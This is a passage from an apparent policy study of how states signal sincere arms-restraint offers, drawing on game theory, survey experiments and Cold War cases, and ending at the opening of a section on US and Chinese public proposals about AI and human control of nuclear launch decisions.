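| Chance that an insincere leader makes the gesture | 60% | 10% |
| Rival's belief after seeing it | 39% | 79% |
| Average value of restraint to the rival | 1.57 | 3.18 |
| Average value of arming to the rival | 2.39 | 2.79 |
| Better choice | Arm | Restrain |

The first gesture increases trust, but only the second is enough for the rival to accept. A rival can therefore sincerely welcome an offer and still turn it down.

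The starting level of trust makes a large difference. A rival that began at 60 percent trust would reach 69 percent after the easily faked gesture, and would reciprocate. This is roughly how 1991 differed from 1985. Gorbachev already trusted Bush considerably, so Bush had less to prove. Bidgood and Revill similarly conclude from the history that a rival can read such signals correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists.

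The rival's decision also depends on how much damage a mistake would do, so a vulnerable state can reasonably refuse an offer that it thinks is probably genuine. If holding back while the first mover arms would leave the rival with −4 points instead of 0, it would need to be about 86 percent sure of the offer before reciprocating, and even the hard-to-fake gesture would not make it that sure.

Repeated weak gestures can persuade a rival that a leader is sincere, but slowly. If each easily faked gesture were independent evidence, the rival's estimate of the probability that the leader is sincere would pass two thirds on the fourth. Renewals of a single test moratorium are weaker evidence than independent gestures, because whatever made it easy for a hostile leader to stop testing in August may still apply in January.

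Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. But players in such a game know what each choice is worth, while officials judging a real offer have to estimate how readily an enemy would fake it, and they often disagree about that. In 1985 some Americans thought the Soviet Union had rushed through its nuclear tests before declaring a halt. If they were sure that an insincere leader would have declared one, then in the example above their belief in the Soviet leader's sincerity would have fallen slightly, from 30 to 28 percent.

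### Costs paid now and costs of breaking a promise

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. He can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, so that the money is spent whatever he does later. Or he can tie his hands by making a public commitment that his own citizens will punish him for breaking.

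*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to research on threats by the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could convincingly threaten to go to war for its interests around the world. Promises of restraint work a little differently. Mobilising an army shows resolve partly because it is expensive, whereas disbanding a tank division saves money but leaves a government less able to attack. Western governments could therefore learn something about Gorbachev's intentions from his 1988 troop cuts, even though the cuts helped his budget.

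Some steps impose both of Fearon's kinds of cost. When Bush scrapped nuclear artillery shells, he gave up a weapon, and his televised promise would have made it embarrassing to build a new one. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types. The sender bears instalment costs over time after the signal, as a government does when it keeps a base closed year after year. The sender bears reducible costs at the start but can partly recover them later. In Quek's experiments, all four types could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

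A leader without elections can sink costs as well as an elected one. Once Soviet workers had cut up a missile, it was as useless as a dismantled American one. Such a leader will usually find it harder to tie his hands, because he controls the press and voters can't remove him. But he may still have to answer to powerful colleagues, as Khrushchev did when his colleagues removed him in October 1964. The political scientist Jessica Weeks has argued that many authoritarian leaders do suffer politically for backing down if the elites around them can punish them.

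The political risk a leader takes at home by making an offer can reassure foreign governments only if they can see it, and the internal politics of a closed regime are hard to see. A leader who has consolidated power can make a bold offer without much resistance, as Gorbachev did after replacing senior officials, but the same freedom also makes it easier to drop the offer later.

Elections don't guarantee that a president will keep a public promise. Many American voters would probably forgive a president who resumed an arms programme after accusing the other side of cheating, and his successor might not feel bound by his promise. Reagan's zero option is one of the better examples of a public commitment that limited a president's choices. It worked partly because he was still in office when the Soviet Union accepted it.

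Allies and other foreign audiences can partly replace voters. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from the ground directly at satellites. The UN General Assembly then passed a resolution on the subject, and 54 companies in 17 countries endorsed the commitment, according to Sarah Erickson, writing in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. She thinks repeated resolutions and regular reporting would make the restraint look more permanent. Unelected leaders can use this method too. Every year since 2014, Russia has brought the UN its own initiative against being the first to put weapons in space. But sponsoring a resolution is easy, and other governments learn little from it about what a country is building.

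### How people react to an enemy's proposal

Kydd and Fearon both concentrate on what a leader does. Experiments suggest that people also react strongly to who he is.

In the 1980s the Stanford psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, with colleagues, asked passers-by about a plan for nuclear disarmament. The plan called for the two superpowers to cut their long-range weapons by 50 percent immediately and get rid of the rest over roughly the next fifteen years. Gorbachev had made this proposal, but the researchers told some people that it came from Reagan and others that it came from a group of unnamed strategic analysts. They counted only the answers of people who said they had not heard of the plan before.

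When people thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 percent said it was fair to both sides or favoured the United States. That fell to 80 percent when they thought the same plan came from the analysts, and to 44 percent when they thought it was Gorbachev's.

Some of this reactive devaluation may have been sensible. An American who could not check the details might have assumed that Gorbachev had spotted an advantage for his own side. Akhromeyev did see one in the Soviet abolition plan of 1986. But the Stanford group found a related effect among students who could judge the terms of a dispute fairly well for themselves. Students who wanted their university to sell its South Africa-related investments thought less of a plan when they heard the university was about to adopt it.

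Israeli Jews have shown the same pattern as Americans during the Cold War. In a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues, participants rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

A leader could try to avoid the problem by letting a neutral government make the proposal, since people liked the proposal almost as much when it was credited to unnamed analysts as when it was credited to Reagan. But he would give up the public credit, which is often one of his reasons for making the offer. It also wouldn't show that he meant to keep the terms.

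### Why a costly signal may persuade the wrong people

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) examined whether prior beliefs affect how people interpret costly signals. They ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. People who needed the least reassurance were the most likely to change their minds. Those who were already suspicious tended to dismiss the evidence, so costly signals increased disagreement.

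Kertzer and colleagues attribute this split to motivated scepticism, the habit of examining unwelcome information more harshly than welcome information. A calculation like Kydd's can produce a similar split without any bias. Two officials may both start with a 30 percent belief that an offer is sincere. If one thinks a hostile leader would almost never make the offer and the other thinks such a leader almost certainly would, the first will end up more convinced that it is sincere.

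When a first mover's main difficulty is a group of hardliners in the rival's government, more concessions may mostly please the officials who already wanted to negotiate. Those officials can still win the argument with the hardliners, though, and a concession may give them better evidence.

People also seem to believe bad news about an adversary more readily than good news. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans read about another state either mobilising troops or removing them. Mobilising even a small part of the army convinced people that the state was hostile, but removing a large part did not convince them that it was conciliatory. If officials react the same way, one hostile act could undo several friendly ones. A first mover that makes concessions in one area while expanding its forces in another could then expect its rival to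 pay more attention to the expansion.

### Hawks and doves

Earlier research had found that hawkish leaders can persuade their own citizens to accept peace more easily than doves can, because voters assume that a hawk would not make a concession without a good reason. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks suspected that hawks would be at a disadvantage abroad, because a foreign audience might wonder why a leader who had always favoured force was suddenly being friendly.

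Researchers ran two survey experiments with American adults in the spring of 2021, one with 2,186 participants and the other with 2,389. All participants read about an imaginary confrontation in the Arctic in 2027, in which the Russian leader announced that he was closing some of his military bases there and might close more. The researchers told some participants that he had a reputation for preferring military solutions and others that he preferred diplomacy, and they varied the number of bases he closed. Participants then said whether the American president should reduce the number of American bases, keep it the same or build more.

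In the first scenario in the table, the United States began with nine bases and Russia with seven. In the other, the numbers were reversed.

| Starting position in the Arctic | Bases Russia closed | Participants in favour of closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States stronger | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States stronger | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
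| United States weaker | 1 of 9 | 18% | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| United States weaker | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

After the same small gesture, participants were 31 percentage points more likely to say that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. Mattes and Weeks had expected a larger gesture to narrow this gap, since a hawk has more room to surprise people, but it did not narrow it significantly.

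The balance of forces mattered as much as reputation. When Russia had nine bases to the United States' seven and closed only one, it would still have been ahead, and very few participants wanted to reciprocate even if they thought the Russian leader was sincere. Support for reciprocating more than doubled when he closed seven bases, which left Russia with two and meant the United States could close some of its own without falling behind.

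A large concession can therefore lead a rival to reciprocate either by convincing it that the first mover wants peace or by making it safer for the rival to hold back. The second effect may explain why these participants responded to a large withdrawal, although those in *Quick on the Draw* did not see one as conciliatory. It also fits the Western reaction to the 1988 troop cuts.

A leader's reputation may help him with one audience and hurt him with the other. Mattes and Weeks suggest that the best combination could be a hawk in the country where resistance to peace is stronger and a dove in the other, with Reagan and Gorbachev as a possible example. One pair of leaders is thin evidence, but the suggestion is still a reasonable warning against assuming that a hawk is always the best person to make peace.

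### What survey subjects cannot show about governments

A government can study satellite photographs, question defectors, compare the offer with earlier statements and ask the other side what it means. It also has months or years to see what the first mover does next. The participants in Mattes and Weeks's survey experiments read a few paragraphs about a foreign leader and gave an opinion, with no way to check whether the Russian leader had really closed a base.

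Survey participants also do not have budgets or careers that depend on the answer, as Soviet generals did. An experiment on individuals cannot reproduce that pressure, or the bargaining between ministries that produces an official reply.

Mattes and Weeks looked for signs that political elites might respond differently. They checked whether age, gender, education, income or interest in politics changed the results, and repeated the analysis on the participants who most resembled elites. Their conclusions held up. Joshua Kertzer, one of the three researchers who studied the Iran deal, has also found that elites and ordinary people usually react similarly to experiments. This makes it more plausible that a foreign minister shares the public's biases, but one with secret intelligence may still reach a different conclusion.

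Nearly all these studies also used American participants. They say little directly about how officials in Moscow or Beijing would judge an American offer.

Historical evidence is imperfect because leaders choose when to make offers. A dove who fears criticism at home may wait until he expects a friendly reply, which would make doves look more persuasive in the historical record than they are. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the leader's reputation at random. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so a result is more believable when it appears in both.

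### What leaders and intelligence services paid attention to

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, used archives to find out what governments relied on when they judged an adversary's intentions. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term. She found that leaders and intelligence services looked at different evidence, and that neither consistently gave costly signals as much weight as theories like Kydd's suggest.

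Leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions from personal meetings. Reagan and Shultz became more confident about Gorbachev as they dealt with him directly, while Weinberger, who had much less contact with him, stayed suspicious. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military forces, which they had the staff and expertise to track.

If this pattern is general, a public speech is badly suited to both foreign leaders and intelligence analysts. A leader may learn more from an hour of private conversation than from a televised promise. Analysts will mainly want to know whether the other side's forces have changed, and the 1988 troop cuts gave them such a change to track.

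Personal impressions can be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, believed after his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 that he could rely on Hitler's word. An insincere leader can be charming in private, so a good impression should count for more when his government's actions support it.

Familiarity may still partly explain why Gorbachev in 1985 and Bush in 1991 met different reactions. Bidgood and Revill point out that Gorbachev had been in office for only a few months when he halted testing and was almost unknown to most of Reagan's officials. Bush had been dealing with Gorbachev since 1985, when Bush was still vice president.

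Yarhi-Milo's three cases all concern democracies judging dictatorships. A Soviet or Chinese leader trying to understand Washington can follow a free press and public hearings in Congress, and might give them more weight than a meeting with the president. He would also hear many conflicting views and could pick out those that confirmed his suspicions, as some Soviet officers probably did with the 1970 American Army journal article.

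### The UN institute's advice on signalling

Bidgood and Revill's 2026 study, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, makes recommendations for governments considering a unilateral initiative. The four that directly concern sincerity are to discuss the step privately with the rival before announcing it, choose a step that requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse, explain its scope and limits in detail, and carry it out publicly whether or not the rival responds. The recommendations are based on three American or Soviet cases: the biological weapons renunciation of 1969, the test moratorium of 1985 and the nuclear cuts of 1991. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that having so few cases limits how widely their findings apply, and they present them as hypotheses.

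The advice about private notice has the weakest support. Gorbachev's short notice in 1985 irritated Washington, but Nixon apparently gave Moscow no notice in 1969, and a treaty still followed. Bush sent a representative to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him, but only on the day of the speech. Bidgood and Revill say it is unclear whether the personal approach, the good relationship or the size of the cuts best explains Gorbachev's friendly reply. Outside their three cases, Moscow rejected Carter's 1977 proposals despite a private preview.

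Giving the rival private notice first is probably a good idea anyway. It has few drawbacks, it lets the rival ask what an ambiguous promise means, and it gives the rival's leader time to prepare an answer before journalists demand one. A leader who only wanted publicity would have some reason to avoid it, because the other side might use the time to prepare a competing announcement, as the Reagan administration did with its invitation to Nevada. The leader should still go public afterwards, because a private promise commits him much less.

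The recommendation that an offer involve a sacrifice fits Kydd's model well, but it can conflict with a government's duty to protect itself. If the rival does nothing, a step that is hard to reverse leaves the government that took it exposed for longer. A permanent step is also not enough to show sincerity if the government hardly values the weapons it destroys, as in 1969. The step has to be one that a hostile government would be especially reluctant to take.

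Detail helps because it makes a broken promise easier to recognise. Yeltsin's 1992 promises lacked detail because he gave fractions without totals, and Putin's 2025 offer lacked detail on missile defence. Being specific is compatible with Osgood's advice, because a leader can be exact about his own step and still leave the rival free to choose its response.

A government can show that it has kept a promise by doing so in public, but it can't show in this way that it is doing nothing else. The United States destroyed its biological weapons publicly, yet the KGB still claimed that the programme continued. The destruction may still have influenced diplomats and other governments, who could support a treaty without sharing the Soviet military's suspicions. Christopher Park, another contributor to the study's annex, suggests that governments could lower suspicion about biological weapons today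 by being more open about biodefence and classified life science research. This would reveal more of the work that visitors to an empty factory cannot see, although some of it is secret for good reasons.

Restraint may also last without convincing the rival that it is sincere. In the same annex, Rabia Akhtar writes that India and Pakistan have each halted nuclear testing since 1998, through repeated crises and without a binding agreement. In her view, such steps can provide time and make behaviour more predictable even when they do not lead to negotiations. Neither government had to decide that the other was sincere, because each could resume testing if the other did.

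A rival can learn more about whether an offer is sincere by asking specific questions. Tong Zhao, who also wrote for the annex, recommends this response to China's proposal on no first use, a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Instead of dismissing the proposal, Zhao suggests asking Beijing about the issues that determine whether such a promise is credible. One question might be how many Chinese missiles are ready to launch at short notice. A refusal to answer would not prove bad faith, because a sincere government might withhold information that would make its forces easier to attack. A specific answer that the other side could check would be better evidence of sincerity than another general assurance.

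## Whether rivals return a concession, and what the first mover loses if they do not

A rival can believe an offer is sincere and still give nothing in return. Statistical studies suggest that the United States, the Soviet Union and China tended to answer cooperation with cooperation during the Cold War, though they usually gave less than they received. The evidence is weaker for arms than for diplomacy in general. A leader who moves first therefore needs to know what he will have left if the rival does nothing.

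### GRIT in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested Osgood's GRIT on volunteers playing versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player always scores more by refusing to cooperate, but both score more if they both cooperate than if neither does.

In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (1983), Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors and had them play 30 rounds against a simulated opponent. In the first ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the next ten, it followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat or cooperated every time, depending on the group. Both cooperators and competitors responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

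Constant cooperation failed even though it was the most generous of the three strategies. Osgood's design for GRIT calls for announcing each step in advance, which may have helped the players see the opponent's moves as a deliberate policy.

An earlier experiment suggests that conciliation works better after some firmness. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) had 60 women threaten a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a woman imposed the penalty, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. It then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Women who had lost ten points were at first more cooperative than those who had lost five or twenty. This fits Osgood's rule that the first mover should keep the ability to retaliate.

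Other experiments favoured tit-for-tat. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes a 1971 study in which teams of male students cooperated more with a tit-for-tat opponent than with two softer opponents that limited how long they retaliated. Neither softer strategy was GRIT, so the study doesn't directly contradict Lindskold's results, but the laboratory evidence is less one-sided than his experiments alone would suggest.

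All these games also assume that both players gain from mutual cooperation. A government may not see an arms agreement that way.

### Forty years of American, Soviet and Chinese behaviour

Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, looked for reciprocity in the behaviour of the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They used events data, which are lists of what governments did and said to each other, with each act scored for how friendly or hostile it was. They applied vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts how one country will treat another from its own recent behaviour and that of the others. If Soviet friendliness improves the prediction of later American friendliness, after allowing for what the United States was already doing, that is evidence of reciprocity.

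A study of three countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, found that cooperative acts tended to bring cooperative replies, and that none of the three became more cooperative after hostile treatment. The United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union. Relations improved over the decades, but by "two steps forward, one step back".

Habit also strongly affected how rivals responded. In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) described the behaviour of all three countries as a fairly stable mixture of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. A ministry that treated a rival coldly last month will probably do so again this month, even if the rival's leader has just offered a concession.

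They also found that when the United States improved its relations with both the Soviet Union and China, those two became more hostile to each other. A concession to one rival can therefore upset another, which a first mover might not expect.

Crescenzi and colleagues report, however, that Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward, also writing in 1990, found no evidence that the countries were responding to each other in the short run. In their analysis, each country mostly continued its own past behaviour, and relations drifted back to a normal level after a crisis or a friendly gesture. Goldstein himself later found "weak reciprocal responses and strong inertia in foreign policy" in relations between the United States and China, meaning that the governments did respond to each other but returned less than they got.

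An exchange of concessions can still work if the rival reciprocates only in part. In Goldstein's mathematical model, limited reciprocity works nearly as well as full reciprocity when both governments care enough about the future. But a leader who promises the public that the rival will quickly make an equal concession will probably disappoint them.

States seem to return hostility more reliably than goodwill. Ward found in 1982 that hostile exchanges between the superpowers were more routine than cooperative ones, and Russell Leng found a similar difference in international crises. But according to Crescenzi and colleagues, Lebovic found in *The Limits of Reciprocity* (2003) that both superpowers tolerated more hostility before retaliating if there had been cooperation beforehand.

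These studies have two limitations as evidence about arms offers. First, they count returning a blow as reciprocity, as well as returning a favour. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein and several colleagues found two-way reciprocity in nearly all the sustained conflicts they examined, but it was not enough to produce lasting cooperation there. Second, the data put very different acts on one scale. A friendly visit and a troop cut both count as cooperation, but a government can return a visit without giving up any weapons.

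### The Soviet concessions of May 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union presented a new disarmament plan to a United Nations subcommittee. It accepted Western governments' proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the armed forces of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for those of Britain and France. It also proposed international control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields.

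Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found that the two sides were by then close to agreement on the main terms. But in September Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, put a reservation on every position the United States had taken before the Geneva summit in July. This meant that the United States no longer stood by proposals the Soviet Union had just moved towards.

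Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that the United States had not wanted an agreement at the time. The two governments were therefore in what game theorists call Deadlock, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Deadlock, at least one side would prefer that both sides arm than that both hold back.

In Deadlock, the first mover can't get its rival to stop arming by proving that it is sincere. In the earlier example, the rival got 4 points if both sides held back and 2 if both armed. If it got only 1 point when both held back, it would keep arming even if it were certain that the first mover was sincere.

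Evangelista used the case to criticise GRIT, which focuses on mistaken beliefs about the enemy, and tit-for-tat, which treats each government as a single player. Neither gives much weight to the groups inside a country that want more weapons. Reagan's refusal to join Gorbachev's test moratorium looks similar, since he thought the United States needed the tests.

Outsiders find it hard to tell Deadlock from distrust, because a government that does not want an agreement can always say that it does not trust the other side. Soviet leaders in 1955 had to guess which they faced. Evangelista's evidence included a June 1955 memorandum from the American defence secretary to Eisenhower, but officials were still withholding much of it in 1982, and he obtained the full text only in 1989.

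If a rival prefers to arm, a first mover may do better to bring in other issues. Crescenzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that a deal across several issues can succeed where reciprocity on arms alone cannot, because it gives the reluctant side something it wants.

### The argument that nobody copies American restraint

The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research organisation in Virginia, published a much more pessimistic review. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) tested the claim that American weapons programmes cause arms races and that American restraint would end them. They examined the main turning points in American nuclear policy since the late 1960s and interviewed participants. They found "virtually no empirical evidence" that other countries copy American restraint.

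People often quote what Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 about Soviet military spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Franklin Miller, a former senior Pentagon and White House official, gave another example: the United States reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, and Moscow did not do the same.

The review is useful evidence against the view that restraint spreads by itself. It is a weaker test of public offers, because most of its historical chapters deal with decisions to build weapons or change nuclear strategy, including the rearmament of the 1980s and Reagan's missile defence programme. A government that builds less because Congress has cut its budget is not proposing anything, and a rival may not know that anyone expects a response.

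Statistical comparisons of GRIT and tit-for-tat support this distinction. Bunn and Holloway report that GRIT proved much more effective in these comparisons because it combines continuing steps with a request for reciprocation. One cooperative act without a request was apparently not enough to overcome the rival's bureaucratic inertia. Optimists and sceptics therefore disagree less about silent restraint than they seem to.

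The choice of cases can decide whether a study finds that rivals return concessions. The United States did not increase its number of long-range missiles between 1966 and 1979, while the Soviet Union kept building. Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass counted this as American restraint and concluded that there was no reason to think the Soviets responded positively on offensive weapons. Bunn and Holloway left the case out because the United States was increasing its striking power during those years by putting several warheads on each missile and, as far as they knew, had not asked the Soviets to reciprocate.

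Their decision is reasonable, but their own list has problems too. It covers the attempts they consider most important, and people tend to remember attempts that produced results. Some of the successes also required little sacrifice, because each superpower only had to refrain from starting something. Neither attacked the other's reconnaissance satellites, and from 1963 both declared that they would not put nuclear weapons in orbit.

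Bunn and Holloway conclude that conditional offers worked best. They may be right, but failed conditional offers are harder to find than failed unconditional ones. If the rival ignores a conditional offer, the leader takes no action, so historians are less likely to include it in a list of measures taken. With an unconditional offer, the leader acts whether or not the rival responds, as Khrushchev did when he sent soldiers home.

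*Three-Way Street* partly avoids this problem because its statistics cover all recorded events, including those that led nowhere. But Goldstein and Freeman also chose six cooperative initiatives to study in detail, and only Gorbachev's test moratorium was mainly an arms offer. The others included President Nixon's 1972 visit to China.

The two sides of this debate can interpret the same episode differently. In 1967 President Johnson suggested to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries hold back on missile defences, and he told Congress that American deployment should wait for talks. When Moscow agreed to negotiate in 1968, American satellites showed that work had stopped at one new defence site near Moscow, which was about two-thirds complete. Bunn and Holloway count this as partial reciprocation, and it helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The sceptical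 review also covers the American decision to forgo missile defences, but concludes overall that others did not match American restraint. Both views have some support, since the Soviet Union limited its defences but kept improving its offensive missiles.

Trachtenberg and colleagues' claim that there is "virtually no empirical evidence" of rivals returning concessions is too strong. Gorbachev announced cuts of his own within eight days of Bush's in 1991, and Russia moved thousands of warheads home. Trachtenberg and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody outside Russia knows how many of those warheads it destroyed.

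### What a leader can lose by moving first

The most obvious loss is a bargaining chip given up for nothing. The usual example is the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and causes less blast damage. American planners wanted it for use against Soviet tanks in Germany. In April 1978 Carter put off production and said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union, which had no neutron bombs, offered only to forgo them too.

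A weapon can lose its bargaining value even when a leader only postpones it. Carter kept the legal right to build the neutron bomb, and Reagan ordered production in 1981, but the United States never deployed it in Germany as planned. The weapon was useful in negotiations only if a West German government would accept it, and that became much harder to arrange after 1978.

Carter may not have given up much. Public opposition in Western Europe might have prevented the neutron bomb's deployment there anyway, in which case Moscow had little reason to offer anything in return for its cancellation.

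The damage to relations with allies was clearer. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had defended the neutron bomb to a reluctant party, and Carter's decision to defer production left him politically vulnerable. Allies may also fear that a leader will trade away something they depend on, as Margaret Thatcher feared when Reagan showed interest in abolishing nuclear weapons. Repairing the alliance can then require new military commitments that make the original offer look less sincere.

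A concession can also become the starting point for the rival's next demand. In the test ban talks the Americans kept lowering the number of inspections they wanted, while the Soviet figure ended about where it had started. Some of the American reductions had good technical reasons, but a Soviet negotiator could easily have concluded that waiting would bring the number down further.

A leader can become attached to terms he has announced publicly. Carter found it hard to retreat from his 1977 proposal after promising to "hang tough". Negotiators can change a number offered in private at the next meeting without anyone accusing the president of surrender.

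A rival may use the first mover's restraint to get ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that governments often enter arms talks to gain an advantage, and that Germany and Japan cheated on naval agreements between the world wars. In a smaller example, when the Soviet Union ended the 1958–61 halt in nuclear testing, the United States needed until the following spring to resume atmospheric tests. The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted far longer, though the Soviet government might have pursued it whatever Nixon did about American biological weapons.

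An unanswered concession can discourage later ones. Khrushchev complained in his memoirs that the West had not followed the Soviet example after he brought troops home and closed foreign bases. Bunn and Holloway think the experience may have convinced older Soviet leaders that unilateral steps were useful only for propaganda. They also suggest that it had the opposite effect on some younger officials, who advised Gorbachev a quarter of a century later.

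### An illustration with missiles

An invented example shows when moving first damages a later bargain. State A plans to build 100 missiles. State B will scrap 60 of its own only if A cancels at least 80.

Suppose A has 100 missiles, B gains one point for each missile A cancels, and B loses 80 points if it scraps 60 of its own. If A bargains before canceling any, it can trade 80 missiles for B's 60. If A cancels 50 first, B gains 50 points without giving anything up. A then has only 50 missiles left to offer, and B will not give up 80 points to gain 50.

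If A suspends 50 of its 100 missiles for a year, B gets temporary relief but no permanent gain, and A can still trade all 100.

This changes if the gesture makes B less afraid of A. B may then need fewer missiles, so it will accept a smaller concession from A in return for scrapping some.

| A's first step | B's price afterwards | Missiles A can still trade | Total A cancels | B scraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
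| None | 80 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Suspends 50 for a year | 80 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Suspends 50 for a year | 70 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Cancels 20 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Cancels 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Cancels 50 | 45 | 50 | 95 | 60 |
| Cancels 50 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 60 |

If A cancels up to 20 of its 100 missiles, a deal is still possible, because A has the 80 that B demands it give up. If A cancels 50, B would have to lower its demand to 50 or fewer before they could make a deal. B would have to lower it to 30 for A to do as well as it would have by bargaining from the start.

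A suspension looks better on these numbers. If it reduces what B demands even slightly, A gives up less for the same 60 missiles. But B may think a one-year pause proves nothing and still demand 80.

The comparison also assumes that ordinary bargaining would work. When talks have stalled because B does not believe that A would carry out any agreement, the outcome in the first row of the table may not be available. Cancelling 95 missiles in return for 60 could then be better than no agreement.

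Governments do not know the least their rivals would accept in a deal, and rivals have good reason to exaggerate it. The two sides may also disagree about the value of a planned weapon, as Washington and Moscow did over the MX missile in 1977.

### Safeguards and what they do to credibility

A time limit is the simplest protection, because a leader who promises a halt until a certain date can resume afterward without breaking his word. It also gives the rival a deadline, though the rival may wait to see whether the halt continues anyway. Gorbachev renewed his test moratorium several times without any American response, which gave Washington little reason to worry about the next deadline.

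The first mover could instead make the restraint last only while the other side matches it. Thomas Schelling, whom Heinrich quotes in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*, imagined a proposal in the form of an action "which continues if matched by corresponding action on the other side." This limits the loss to whatever happens before the first mover notices that the rival is not responding.

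Reciprocity also depends on each side seeing clearly what the other has done. Two governments that strictly copy each other can fall into a cycle of retaliation that neither wanted if one wrongly thinks the other has cheated. In computer tournaments run by Robert Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu, a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgave a bad move did best when 1 percent of moves were mistakes. A version that accepted punishment for its own errors did better when mistakes were more common. A government applying these findings would investigate a missed response before ending its restraint, and would accept a somewhat larger risk of being cheated.

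A reversible step is safer only if the government can reverse it quickly, which gets harder as scientists leave, factories close and allies change their minds. Keeping everything ready avoids this problem, but the preparations may frighten the rival. Kennedy's government went on planning improvements to its Pacific test base after his 1963 pledge. This was a sensible precaution, but a suspicious Soviet officer could have seen it as proof that the pledge would not last.

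A leader who gives up something of little military value limits the damage to their own side if the rival never responds. Nixon did this with biological weapons and Bush with nuclear artillery. But Heinrich quotes the political scientist Harald Müller's warning that arms control may end up "constraining the armaments of yesterday". The rival may worry more about the weapons that come next.

All of these protections make the offer weaker evidence of A's good intentions, because a hostile leader would also be happy to pause for a year, keep his factories ready or scrap a weapon he no longer wanted. If A's first step carries no risk, B learns almost nothing from it.

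Private soundings are the main exception. A leader can ask what the rival would do in return and still take a step that is hard to undo. Bunn and Holloway found that the two sides had usually talked before one made a concession that the other returned. The talks may not have caused the reciprocation, because a leader who hears a discouraging answer may drop the idea. But soundings are still useful if they prevent a hopeless offer. The leader also has to heed the answer, which Carter did not do in 1977.

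The first mover can also look for a step that a peaceful government can take safely but that would hinder an aggressive one. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tank divisions from East Germany came close to being such a step. These steps are harder to find with long-range nuclear missiles, because a government can use the same missile to deter an attack or to make one. Some scholars doubt that weapons in general can be divided neatly into offensive and defensive ones, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

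A government can also begin with a suspension and make it permanent once the rival responds. In the missile example, A could suspend 50 missiles and start cancelling them only after B takes some of its own off duty. The suspension is still weak evidence of good faith, so the plan works best if B is already willing to take a small risk. If B is deeply suspicious, it may do nothing during the year, and A will have to choose between ending the suspension and taking a larger risk.

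A stronger country can usually take that larger risk more easily. Bush could scrap thousands of short-range warheads in 1991 because the United States would still have had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack even if Gorbachev had done nothing. A country with a few hundred warheads could not try a cut that large. The rival may also find it easier to respond when the stronger side moves first, because it can do so without falling further behind.

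## What American and Chinese leaders have publicly offered on AI

American and Chinese leaders have made several public proposals on AI since 2023. Neither side has announced a halt or a cap on its own AI development, whereas Kennedy and Gorbachev each announced a halt to nuclear tests. The step most like those Cold War cases is a promise that a person, not a computer, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

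### Human control of nuclear launch decisions

In July 2022, before a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper on how nuclear states should behave. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They asked for nothing in return. They described the promise as consistent with their long-standing policy, so none of them had to change anything. This was a unilateral initiative but not a public leader offer, because it appeared in a government paper and no president announced it.

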